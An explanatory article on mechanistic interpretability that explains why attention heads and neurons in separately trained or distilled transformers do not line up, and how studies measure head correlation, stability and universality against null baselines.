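# Comparing circuits across neural networks whose components do not correspond

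## Why the parts of two networks do not line up

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs in terms of the network's own parts. Most of its results concern a single network. For example, a researcher takes GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks a task the model performs well, and finds the parts that perform it. Such a result is hard to extend to a second network that was trained separately, because there is no reason to expect parts at the same address, such as layer 9, head 1, to be related. Some of the causes are algebraic and hold for every transformer. Others depend on the sizes and history of the two networks. In one common case, a student network starts as a partial copy of its teacher, which gives a correspondence between their parts.

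### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Between input and output, it holds one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final linear map turns the stream into logits.

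Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. The attention part consists of several heads running side by side. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors, one row per token. A head then computes

$$\text{head}(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

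where the four $W$ matrices (query, key, value and output) hold the head's learned weights and $d_h$ is its width, often 64 or 128. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern, a table of the weights that each position places on the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ determines which tokens it reads from, and the product $W_V W_O$ determines what it copies from them. Because the outputs of the heads simply add up, a single head makes a natural unit of analysis. Heads and MLP layers are the components from which researchers usually build circuits.

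In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that is faithful to its behaviour on a task. In the indirect object task, for example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run this sentence but replace the values outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. They accept the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 per cent of the model's performance, and such circuits often contain under 5 per cent of the model's connections.

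Researchers find a circuit's components by intervening on the network. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, ablate a component by replacing its output with an average taken over corrupted prompts, and keep it in the circuit if this lowers the logit difference by at least 20 per cent. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, and a difference of $x$ makes the right answer $e^x$ times as likely as the wrong one. When GPT-2 had to continue a run of numbers, its average logit difference was 6.12, or odds of about 450 to 1. Ablating the whole circuit lowered it to −0.28, which makes the wrong number slightly more likely. Activation patching works in the opposite direction, in that the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, copies in one activation from the clean run, and measures how far this restores the right answer.

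Direct logit attribution takes less compute because it needs no intervention. It measures how much of an answer's score comes directly from each component. This is possible because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the map from it to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) uses this technique on a year-comparison task and finds that the contribution peaks at layer 9 in GPT-2 and layer 4 in its student. The technique misses any effect a component has through later components.

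In distillation, developers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a student that was 40 per cent smaller than its teacher and kept 97 per cent of the teacher's score on a set of language-understanding tests. The core of their training loss compares the two networks' probabilities for each word, softened by a "temperature" so that the teacher's small probabilities also count. A loss on outputs does not constrain which attention head does what inside the student, so a head's layer and number in the teacher may not identify the head that does the same job in the student.

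### Relabellings that leave the function unchanged

The simplest reason an address carries no meaning is that a layer adds up its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering $\pi$ of the $h$ heads in a layer,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{head}_i(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \text{head}_{\pi(i)}(X).$$

A GPT-2 layer computes exactly the same thing in all 479,001,600 possible orders of its twelve attention heads. The label "Head 1" refers only to where a head's weights are stored. When training starts from random weights, chance determines which function ends up at each location.

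A second freedom sits inside each head. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, multiply the query weights by it and the key weights by its inverse transpose, and it cancels:

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

The value and output weights can likewise be changed by an invertible matrix $N$ without affecting the head's output, because $(W_V N)(N^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$. For a head of width 64, $N$ and the corresponding matrix $M$ for the query and key weights each contain 4,096 freely chosen numbers. Two heads can therefore have query matrices that look nothing alike and still attend identically. For this reason, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the two products, rather than the individual matrices, as the canonical description of a head. If the query and key maps also have bias terms, those must change with the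 weights. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) work this out in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* for the case where $M$ and $N$ are rotations.

Newer architectures narrow this freedom somewhat. Many models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on position, so $M$ has to be compatible with all of those rotations. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), if the rotation frequencies all differ, $M$ can only turn and rescale each two-dimensional plane separately. In some models, a group of heads also shares one set of keys and values, so the whole group has to share one change on the value side, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes. GPT-2 has neither feature, so it keeps the full freedom.

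The residual stream has a symmetry of its own. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so that $QQ^\top = I$. Suppose we replace the stream $X$ by $XQ$ throughout, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the right, and multiply every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $Q^\top$ on the left. Each read then gives $XQQ^\top W = XW$, as before. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

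They set aside normalisation, though, and normalisation decides how far the remark holds. Before a component reads the stream, the model rescales it. One common scheme, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its length (up to a constant), and rotation does not alter length, so

$$\text{RMSNorm}(XQ) = \text{RMSNorm}(X)\,Q.$$

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) use this to prove that the rotated network gives the same outputs as the original. The older scheme, LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This treats one direction, the vector of all ones, differently from the others, and a general rotation moves that direction, so the proof does not apply to LayerNorm directly. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore fold the subtraction into the preceding weights, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model.

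RMSNorm and LayerNorm usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that far fewer changes of coordinates preserve the model's output if these gains are left in place. An RMSNorm model with distinct gains permits reordering the coordinates and flipping the sign of any of them. A LayerNorm model also permits reordering, but signs can only be flipped on all coordinates at once. Full rotations are possible only after the gains are absorbed into neighbouring weights. In Sweeney's numerical tests, permitted changes moved the logits of seven models by no more than 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, moved them by 105.8. Even with the gains in place, coordinate 17 of one network can correspond to coordinate 203 of another.

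MLP layers raise a smaller difficulty. Their hidden units can change places freely, since for any permutation matrix $P$

$$\phi(XW_1P + b_1P)\,P^\top W_2 = \phi(XW_1 + b_1)\,W_2,$$

where $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. But there is only one MLP per layer, so someone who treats the whole MLP as a component has no order within the layer to worry about, only depth.

Sweeney proves that no rule can recover the correct pairing of two networks' coordinates from their behaviour alone. Suppose a rule takes the input-output behaviour of networks A and B and returns a pairing. Shuffling B's coordinates in one of the permitted ways does not change B's behaviour, so the rule returns the same pairing, but the correct pairing has changed with the shuffle. A method of comparison therefore has to use internal features that the relabellings leave alone or change in a known way. Attention patterns are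 useful here because their rows and columns stand for tokens, which both networks share. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across training runs on that basis. Other methods search the symmetries for the relabelling that brings two networks closest together.

Two separately trained networks may differ in more than how their parts are labelled. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of one architecture, trained from different random starts, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. The paper adds that the weights do not line up even after rotation, because several weight settings produce the same activations. Sweeney found a weak match between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two generations of one model family. The best-fitting rotation from one to the other reached an $R^2$ of only 0.146 on new text, and the best reordering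 scored −0.742, worse than guessing the average. The two models come from different pretraining runs, so this result does not contradict a hypothesis about random starts, but it suggests that relabelling accounts for a modest part of the difference outside the most tightly matched pairs.

### Unequal numbers, merged and split functions

Everything so far assumes that the two networks have the same number of heads. DistilGPT-2, which was distilled from GPT-2, has 6 layers of 12 heads, or 72 in total, while GPT-2 has 144. Any one-to-one pairing therefore leaves half of GPT-2's heads unmatched.

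Nor is the number of heads that perform a function fixed by the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* gives the identity

$$\text{head}(X; W_{QK}, W_{OV}) = \text{head}(X; W_{QK}, \alpha W_{OV}) + \text{head}(X; W_{QK}, (1-\alpha) W_{OV}),$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. One head is exactly equal to two heads with the same attention pattern, each of which writes a share of the output. This matters for any score computed head by head. Suppose a head in one network directly adds 2 to the logit difference, and another network divides the same work equally between two heads. Direct logit attribution then gives one head a score of 2 and the others a score of 1 each, though the mechanism is the same. With a cut-off at 1.5, the second network would appear to lack the mechanism altogether.

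Real networks show a similar but less tidy pattern. Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have larger circuits for the same task, but the algorithm and the types of head stayed recognisable. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models of four sizes, though the larger models use more of them for the same work. The paper identifies the heads separately at each size, because finding a head in one model does not show which heads play the same role in another.

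Distillation can change how functions are divided among components. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama-3.1-8B with a student half its size. They report that students rely more heavily on fewer components, combine several functions in a single head or MLP, and drop some functions. For example, a head in one of GPT-2's early layers attends to earlier members of a number sequence, but they found no head in DistilGPT-2 that does the same. When a student head combines the functions of two teacher heads, it corresponds to both, so any one-to-one pairing will misrepresent it.

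The problem arises even within a single training run. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160M through training and saw individual heads lose a function while others took it up, even though the overall algorithm for the indirect object task stayed the same. Relabelling can't explain this mismatch, because each head kept the same index throughout training.

### Students that start as copies

In some pairs of networks, parts of one were copied from the other. Sanh and colleagues gave DistilBERT the same vector width as its teacher, BERT, and half the layers, and initialised it by copying every other layer from BERT. Head 5 of a copied layer therefore starts as an exact duplicate of head 5 in the source layer. Each head in the student corresponds to a teacher head with the same index within its layer, and a known rule relates their layer numbers. Starting from random weights instead lowered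 the student's score on their language-understanding benchmark by 3.69 points, a larger drop than removing any single term of the loss caused. Developers get a similar starting point by pruning, where they cut layers out of the teacher and train what is left. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, the Llama student that Haskins and Adams studied, was made this way. Whether DistilGPT-2 also inherited its heads matters for every comparison between it and GPT-2.

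Sweeney gives strong evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream keep their inherited correspondence through further training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was made by distilling reasoning behaviour into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For every coordinate, the best match in that parent was the coordinate with the same index, a score of 1.000. A sibling from the same base scored 0.915, and the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.002. Sweeney also found some functional evidence by moving an adapter (a small set of add-on weights) from Qwen2.5-Math to the Qwen2.5 base model with no relabelling. This raised accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews from 0.549 for the base model alone to 0.844. In the reverse direction the gain was slight, from 0.630 to 0.654, but fitting a new correspondence did not improve on it.

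Results about coordinates may not hold for heads, and these descendants kept all their layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* offers one encouraging result for heads. The 189 heads identified in the Qwen3-4B base model retained 79 per cent of the effect in the instruction-tuned version, while a random set of the same size retained none. A student with half its teacher's layers is a harder case, because a head copied from late in the teacher now reads a residual stream to which only half as many layers have written, and training has to adapt the head to that change. Even when we know which teacher head a student's head was copied from, what it does now remains to be tested.

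Developers can also impose a correspondence through the training loss. *TinyBERT* (2019) uses a function $n = g(m)$ to assign a teacher layer $n$ to each student layer $m$, and trains the student layer to imitate the attention and output of that teacher layer. DistilBERT imposes a weaker correspondence, using a loss term that pulls the directions of the student's internal vectors towards those of the teacher's.

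How to interpret a similarity between two networks depends on how they were initialized. If two networks that started from different random weights both develop the same kind of attention head, that is evidence that training tends to produce the mechanism. But if a student has such a head in the same place as its teacher, the head may have come from weights that the developers copied from the teacher. Readers cannot tell which explanation applies unless the comparison reports how the student was initialized.

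### Five senses of "the same circuit"

When components cannot be matched by their addresses, it is less clear what it means for two networks to share a circuit. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond. The proposal borrows from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about cell types across brains that differ in their details.

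| Axis | What has to agree | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components meet the same functional definition | Both models have heads that perform function X |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | These heads emerge after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit at a similar absolute or relative depth | These heads lie halfway up the model |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | These heads come in the layer after heads that perform Y |
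| Configurational | They have a similar geometry in weights or activations | These heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads do well on four of this scheme's five axes. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. These heads occur in models of many sizes, follow similar paths through training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and by definition depend on another head that attends to the previous token. The symmetries cause the most trouble for the fifth axis, the configurational one, because a single head can have infinitely many settings of its weights without any change in what it does. Configurational claims therefore have to concern quantities such as $W_Q W_K^\top$, and comparing even those between networks requires a common set of residual coordinates.

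Trott holds that only functional agreement is necessary for calling two circuits the same, and that the other axes add confidence, though how much depends on the pair. Agreement in position would be informative for two networks trained from random starts, but almost uninformative for a student with copied layers, which had it from the outset. Functional agreement can also be loose, because components that fit the same definition can have opposite effects on a task. Tigges and colleagues studied copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already occurred. In the original GPT-2 circuit for the indirect object task, these heads hurt performance by pushing down the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by pushing down the wrong one.

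To try the scheme out, Trott took about the simplest head there is, one that attends to the immediately preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) with nine random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights; the architecture and the data stay the same. Each model read the Natural Stories Corpus, ten English stories of around a thousand words, at 16 checkpoints. With $A$ again the head's attention pattern, its score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

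$$\frac{A_{2,1} + A_{3,2} + \dots + A_{n,n-1}}{n-1},$$

the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the one before it.

The timing was very regular across models. Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint and fitted one smooth curve of training time to all the models together, which accounted for nearly all the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$). Previous-token attention began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of two models of different sizes at 0.95. Larger models, though, started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak.

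Trott describes previous-token heads as systematic in "when but not where they appear". In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers and a general decline towards the later ones, but this gives little basis for predicting where the heads will form in a new model.

The contrast between timing and position is probably real, but the evidence for each has different limits. The timing figure is based on the best head anywhere in the network rather than on a particular head, so it shows only that every model acquires such a head on schedule. Nearly all the models' curves also rise from very little to a plateau, and time will explain most of the variance in any set of curves with that shape. The checkpoints around the take-off are far apart (steps 256, 512 and 1,000), so differences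 in onset of less than a factor of two are hard to see. When Trott instead scored the heads by the ratio of previous-token attention to self-attention, the developmental results held but the positional ones changed, so how far position varies depends partly on how one picks out the heads.

The larger gap, which Trott acknowledges, is that the study identifies heads by where they attend and never removes one to see what the model loses. It compares seeds along the developmental and positional axes but does not test the functional axis, the only one Trott considers indispensable.

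## Correlating attention heads pair by pair

Researchers use "head correlation" for two different quantities. One of them, pattern similarity, describes two heads. A researcher runs both networks on the same prompts, records each head's attention pattern or output, and measures how alike the records are. The other, influence correlation, describes two whole networks. Here the researcher pairs up their heads by some rule, ablates each head in turn to get its influence score, and correlates the scores across the pairs. If head $i$ of one network has influence $x_i$ and its partner $\pi(i)$ in the other has influence $y_{\pi(i)}$, then

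$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_{\pi(i)}-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_{\pi(i)}-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Two heads with a pattern similarity of 0.9 attend to much the same tokens. An influence correlation of 0.9 means that where one network depends heavily on a head, the other tends to depend heavily on that head's partner.

Two heads can do the same job but differ in influence, or have equal influence and do unrelated jobs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped GPT-2's circuit for the indirect object task, identified "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Ablating all of them at once lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. A network with the same name movers but no backups would depend on them far more.

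### Influence scores across paired heads

Influence correlation is simplest when each head already has a known counterpart. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) correlates the importance of each BERT head on one dataset with its importance on another. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares head scores between related checkpoints to see whether a language model keeps its retrieval heads when developers adapt it to other kinds of input. It correlates the ranks of all the heads, and separately compares the overlap between the two sets of top heads with the overlap expected by chance.

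When heads have no inherited correspondence, the pairing rule can determine the correlation. *Circuit Distillation* (2025), for instance, pairs each student head with the teacher heads whose ablation has the most similar impact. Correlating influence scores over those pairs would be circular because they were chosen for similar influence, though the pairing may be sensible for training. Keeping only the most influential heads also changes the correlation, because it narrows the spread of the scores.

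The scores themselves can be fragile. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated GPT-2's heads on a copying task in two ways that differed only in where they intervened inside the attention block. The two sets of influence scores correlated at 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. One of the two implementations was a mistake, but an easy one to make, and it would ruin any comparison with a second network. Small scores also add noise. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), most heads had low importance, and five fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained weights agreed only weakly on which heads survived pruning (a kappa of 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

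Some measures combine the two quantities. Haskins and Adams match each teacher component to its most similar student component and average

$$S \times \bigl(1 - |I_T - I_S|\bigr)$$

over the matches, where $S$ is the similarity of the two components' activations and $I_T$ and $I_S$ are their influence scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two idle heads, with influence near zero in both networks, get full marks on the second factor. As a result, the score can be high mainly because most components matter little in either network. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which differ in architecture and are not teacher and student, still scored 0.77 on number sequences, against 0.95 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. The informative part of this scale evidently starts a long way above zero.

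### Two small attention patterns

Pattern similarity needs no ablation, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose two heads read the three tokens "Mary saw John". Head $A$ attends mostly to the previous token and head $B$ mostly to the first:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.1&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0.7&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row contains one token's attention weights, which sum to 1. The zeros above the diagonal come from the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. The top row is always 1, 0, 0, because the first token can attend only to itself.

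To get the cosine, write each table out as a list of nine numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum B_{ij}^2}}=\frac{1.79}{\sqrt{2.22}\,\sqrt{2.06}}=0.84.$$

The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from every entry first. A pattern over $n$ tokens has $n^2$ entries that sum to $n$, so the mean is always $1/n$, and subtracting it lowers each of the three sums by exactly 1:

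$$r=\frac{1.79-1}{\sqrt{2.22-1}\,\sqrt{2.06-1}}=0.69.$$

The top row also contributes exactly 1 to each sum, so for any causal pattern, the Pearson correlation over the full table equals the cosine with the top row deleted. Switching from cosine to Pearson removes the forced agreement in the top row, but the forced zeros in the other rows still count as agreement. If we keep only the five entries that the architecture doesn't fix, the Pearson correlation is −0.03. The same two heads can score 0.84 or roughly zero, depending on how we treat the fixed entries.

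Longer prompts reduce part of this effect. If a previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous token and a first-token head puts all its attention on the first, they agree only in the first two rows. Their cosine is then $2/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty.

Haskins and Adams apply the same formulas to head outputs. But in separately trained networks, a low cosine between outputs may simply reflect that the networks' residual streams use different coordinates.

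### Retraining the same architecture

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues tested whether training the same architecture on the same data produces the same attention heads each time. They covered 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with either Adam or AdamW. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimiser. They trained each small configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 configuration 5 times, changing only the random seed, for a total of 1,210 networks.

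They chose one run as an anchor and compared each of its heads with every head in the same layer of another run. The comparison was the cosine between attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. They kept the best match and averaged it over all the other runs. With $A_i^m(p)$ the pattern of head $i$ in anchor run $m$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ runs in total, the head's stability is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\bigl(A_i^m(p),A_j^n(p)\bigr).$$

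In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the output. Other architectures showed a similar pattern. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in models with 8 or 12 layers, stability was lowest around the middle. Allowing matches between heads in different layers raised the scores slightly. The best match for most heads was still in the same layer, but for middle-layer heads it was often in a neighbouring one. This is consistent with Trott's observation that previous-token heads shift by a layer between seeds.

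AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. It left the quality of the models' predictions almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. That correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with four or more layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (In the two-layer models it is always 1 or −1, since any two points lie on a line.)

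Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact. A more mundane explanation is the causal mask, which makes even unrelated heads attend similarly on short prompts. Both could contribute, and the raw scores do not separate their effects.

The dip in stability in the middle layers is open to a similar doubt. Bali and colleagues compared heads within each layer of the same network and found that they resemble one another in early and late layers and are most distinct in the middle layers. Where all the heads in a layer look alike, any head from another run will match well. Some of the high stability in early and late layers must therefore come from this resemblance, and the dip may be weaker evidence about reproducibility than it seems.

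To see whether unstable heads matter, the team ablated each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they correlated this drop in performance with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative with depth, which suggests that unstable heads matter more in later layers. With eight heads in a layer, chance alone produces correlations of around ±0.38, so only the trend across layers provides much evidence.

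Bali and colleagues also concluded that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. But they scored the heads with the cosine and the stream with CKA, a 0 to 1 measure of whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar, and the two measures have different chance levels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA between unrelated representations rises with their width relative to the number of inputs. For random noise of width 512 on 100 inputs, linear CKA averages about 0.84. Bali and colleagues used a different version of CKA, and real activations vary in far fewer directions than noise does, so their chance level was probably lower, but they did not subtract it. Their conclusion may still be right, because the stream is a sum, and a sum can stay the same while its parts exchange roles, as heads did during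 the training of Pythia-160M. A fair test would also apply CKA to the heads' outputs and compare each score with its own chance level.

### Attention to the first token

Like the causal mask, attention sinks make unrelated heads look alike: many heads place most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. They counted only attention from tokens in the second half of each input, because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. On average across the heads of layers 4 to 11, these tokens gave 0.563 of their attention to the first token. This depended on the first token's position and hardly at all on its content. Erasing the content left the figure at 0.561, whereas giving the token the position code of the second token cut it to 0.017.

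Now suppose two heads each put 0.563 on the first token and the remaining 0.437 on one other token, a different one for each head. They disagree about everything in the text, yet the cosine between their rows is

$$\frac{0.563^2}{0.563^2+0.437^2}=0.62.$$

If the two heads spread their remaining attention thinly over many tokens, the cosine moves closer to 1. The Pearson correlation hardly helps, since it is 0.60 for a row of thirty tokens.

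Sink heads also tend to do little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated single heads and found that removing those with the highest attention to the opening marker had minimal effect on scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Sink heads also look alike in every run, so they count as stable. A later layer with several sink heads would therefore show the reported link between instability and importance even if instability itself did not make heads important.

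### The best of many candidates

Searching for the best match inflates the score further. Suppose a researcher compares one teacher head with all 72 heads of DistilGPT-2, all unrelated to it, using 20 independent data points. Each correlation has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{19}=0.23$. The largest of 72 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.39 standard deviations above the mean, which gives $r \approx 0.55$. The exact average is slightly lower, 0.52, because correlations cannot exceed 1. A researcher who reports only the best match will therefore tend to report a sizeable correlation between unrelated heads.

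| Independent points | Best of 12 (one layer) | Best of 72 (DistilGPT-2) | Best of 144 (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Adding candidates raises the average slowly. Gröger and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Adding data points lowers it much faster, but the points have to be independent, and the entries of an attention pattern are not. A 40-token prompt has 820 entries on or below the diagonal, but each row sums to 1 and neighbouring rows are often similar, so the number to use in the left-hand column is well below 820.

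### Universal neurons

Work on single neurons has handled this problem better. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It produces one number per token, so a researcher can correlate two neurons directly over the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did so for GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron they found the best match anywhere in another model. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which blends its neurons together. The difference between the two results is the excess correlation:

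$$\varrho_i=\max_j r(v_i,v_j)-\max_j r\bigl(v_i,(RV)_j\bigr),$$

where $v_i$ holds neuron $i$'s activations, $V$ those of a whole layer in the other model, and $R$ is the random matrix. Both terms take the best of equally many candidates on the same text, so most of the selection effect cancels. The blended layer also keeps nearly all the information in the original. A high excess therefore means that the match is with a particular neuron rather than with the layer in general.

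Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess over the four other models and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed, compared with 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74 per cent after 100,000 steps, 5.56 per cent after 200,000 and 5.71 per cent after 300,000. These figures depend heavily on the threshold used. At 300,000 steps, the share is 11.33 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. This rate was lowest in layers 2 to 5 and above 90 per cent in layers 10 and 11.

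Nandan and colleagues found that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing the non-universal ones changed them very little. Taken at face value, this means that about 5 per cent of the neurons account for most of the MLPs' contribution. That would be remarkable, and a control group of equal size from the same layers would make it easier to believe.

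These percentages can't be compared directly with Bali and colleagues' stability of 0.70, because the neuron studies subtract a baseline before counting and the head study reports raw scores. The higher figure for heads is therefore not evidence that heads are more universal than neurons.

### Building a null baseline

Heads need a different baseline, since a random blend of attention patterns is no longer an attention pattern. The usual solution is to break the link between the two networks' inputs and see what score remains. Gröger and colleagues developed such a procedure for comparing whole layers, and it carries over to heads:

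1. Define the score completely. An example is the highest average cosine between one teacher head and any of the student's 72 heads.
2. Shuffle the prompts for the student only, so that the teacher's pattern on one prompt meets the student's pattern on another. Use the same shuffle for all the student's heads.
3. Compute the score again from the beginning, including the search for the best match.
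4. Repeat this, say, 200 times, and take as the threshold $\tau$ the value that only 5 per cent of the results exceed.
5. Convert the real score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or to zero if it falls below $\tau$.

A best match of 0.90 becomes 0.33 with a threshold of 0.85, and 0.86 with a threshold of 0.30. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real match also gives a p-value, which cannot be lower than 1/201 with 200 shuffles.

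Repeating the search within every shuffle corrects for selection. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks and took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. The raw maximum rose as they increased the depth from 2 to 128 layers, and it still rose when they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum. The increase disappeared only when they recomputed the maximum within each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since used the same procedure.

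For attention patterns, it is best to shuffle whole prompts of equal length and keep the positions within each prompt fixed. The baseline then includes the effects of the mask and of attention to the first token, so any correlation above it reflects similar responses to the text itself. Prompts from the same template are not independent, so the shuffle has to take these groups into account.

This baseline gives a real previous-token head a corrected score of zero, because the head has the same pattern on every prompt and shuffling changes nothing. For heads like that, it is more useful to compare against the other heads at the same depth or the heads of an untrained network.

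The correction can also hide real matches. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that when chance levels differ between layers, the highest one sets the threshold for the maximum, and this alone can hide a real trend. Among heads, the sinks would set the threshold. If unrelated sinks reach 0.9 on shuffled prompts, a true match of 0.7 between two heads that respond to content will fall below it. One remedy is to express each pair's score as the number of standard deviations above the mean of its own shuffles, then take the maximum of those values in both the real and the shuffled data.

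### Equal attention, different information

Even a perfect match that exceeds a sound baseline covers only half of what a head does, because it compares $A$ and ignores $W_VW_O$. If two heads have the same pattern but their $W_VW_O$ matrices have opposite signs, their pattern similarity is exactly 1, even though, given the same input, one adds to the residual stream what the other subtracts.

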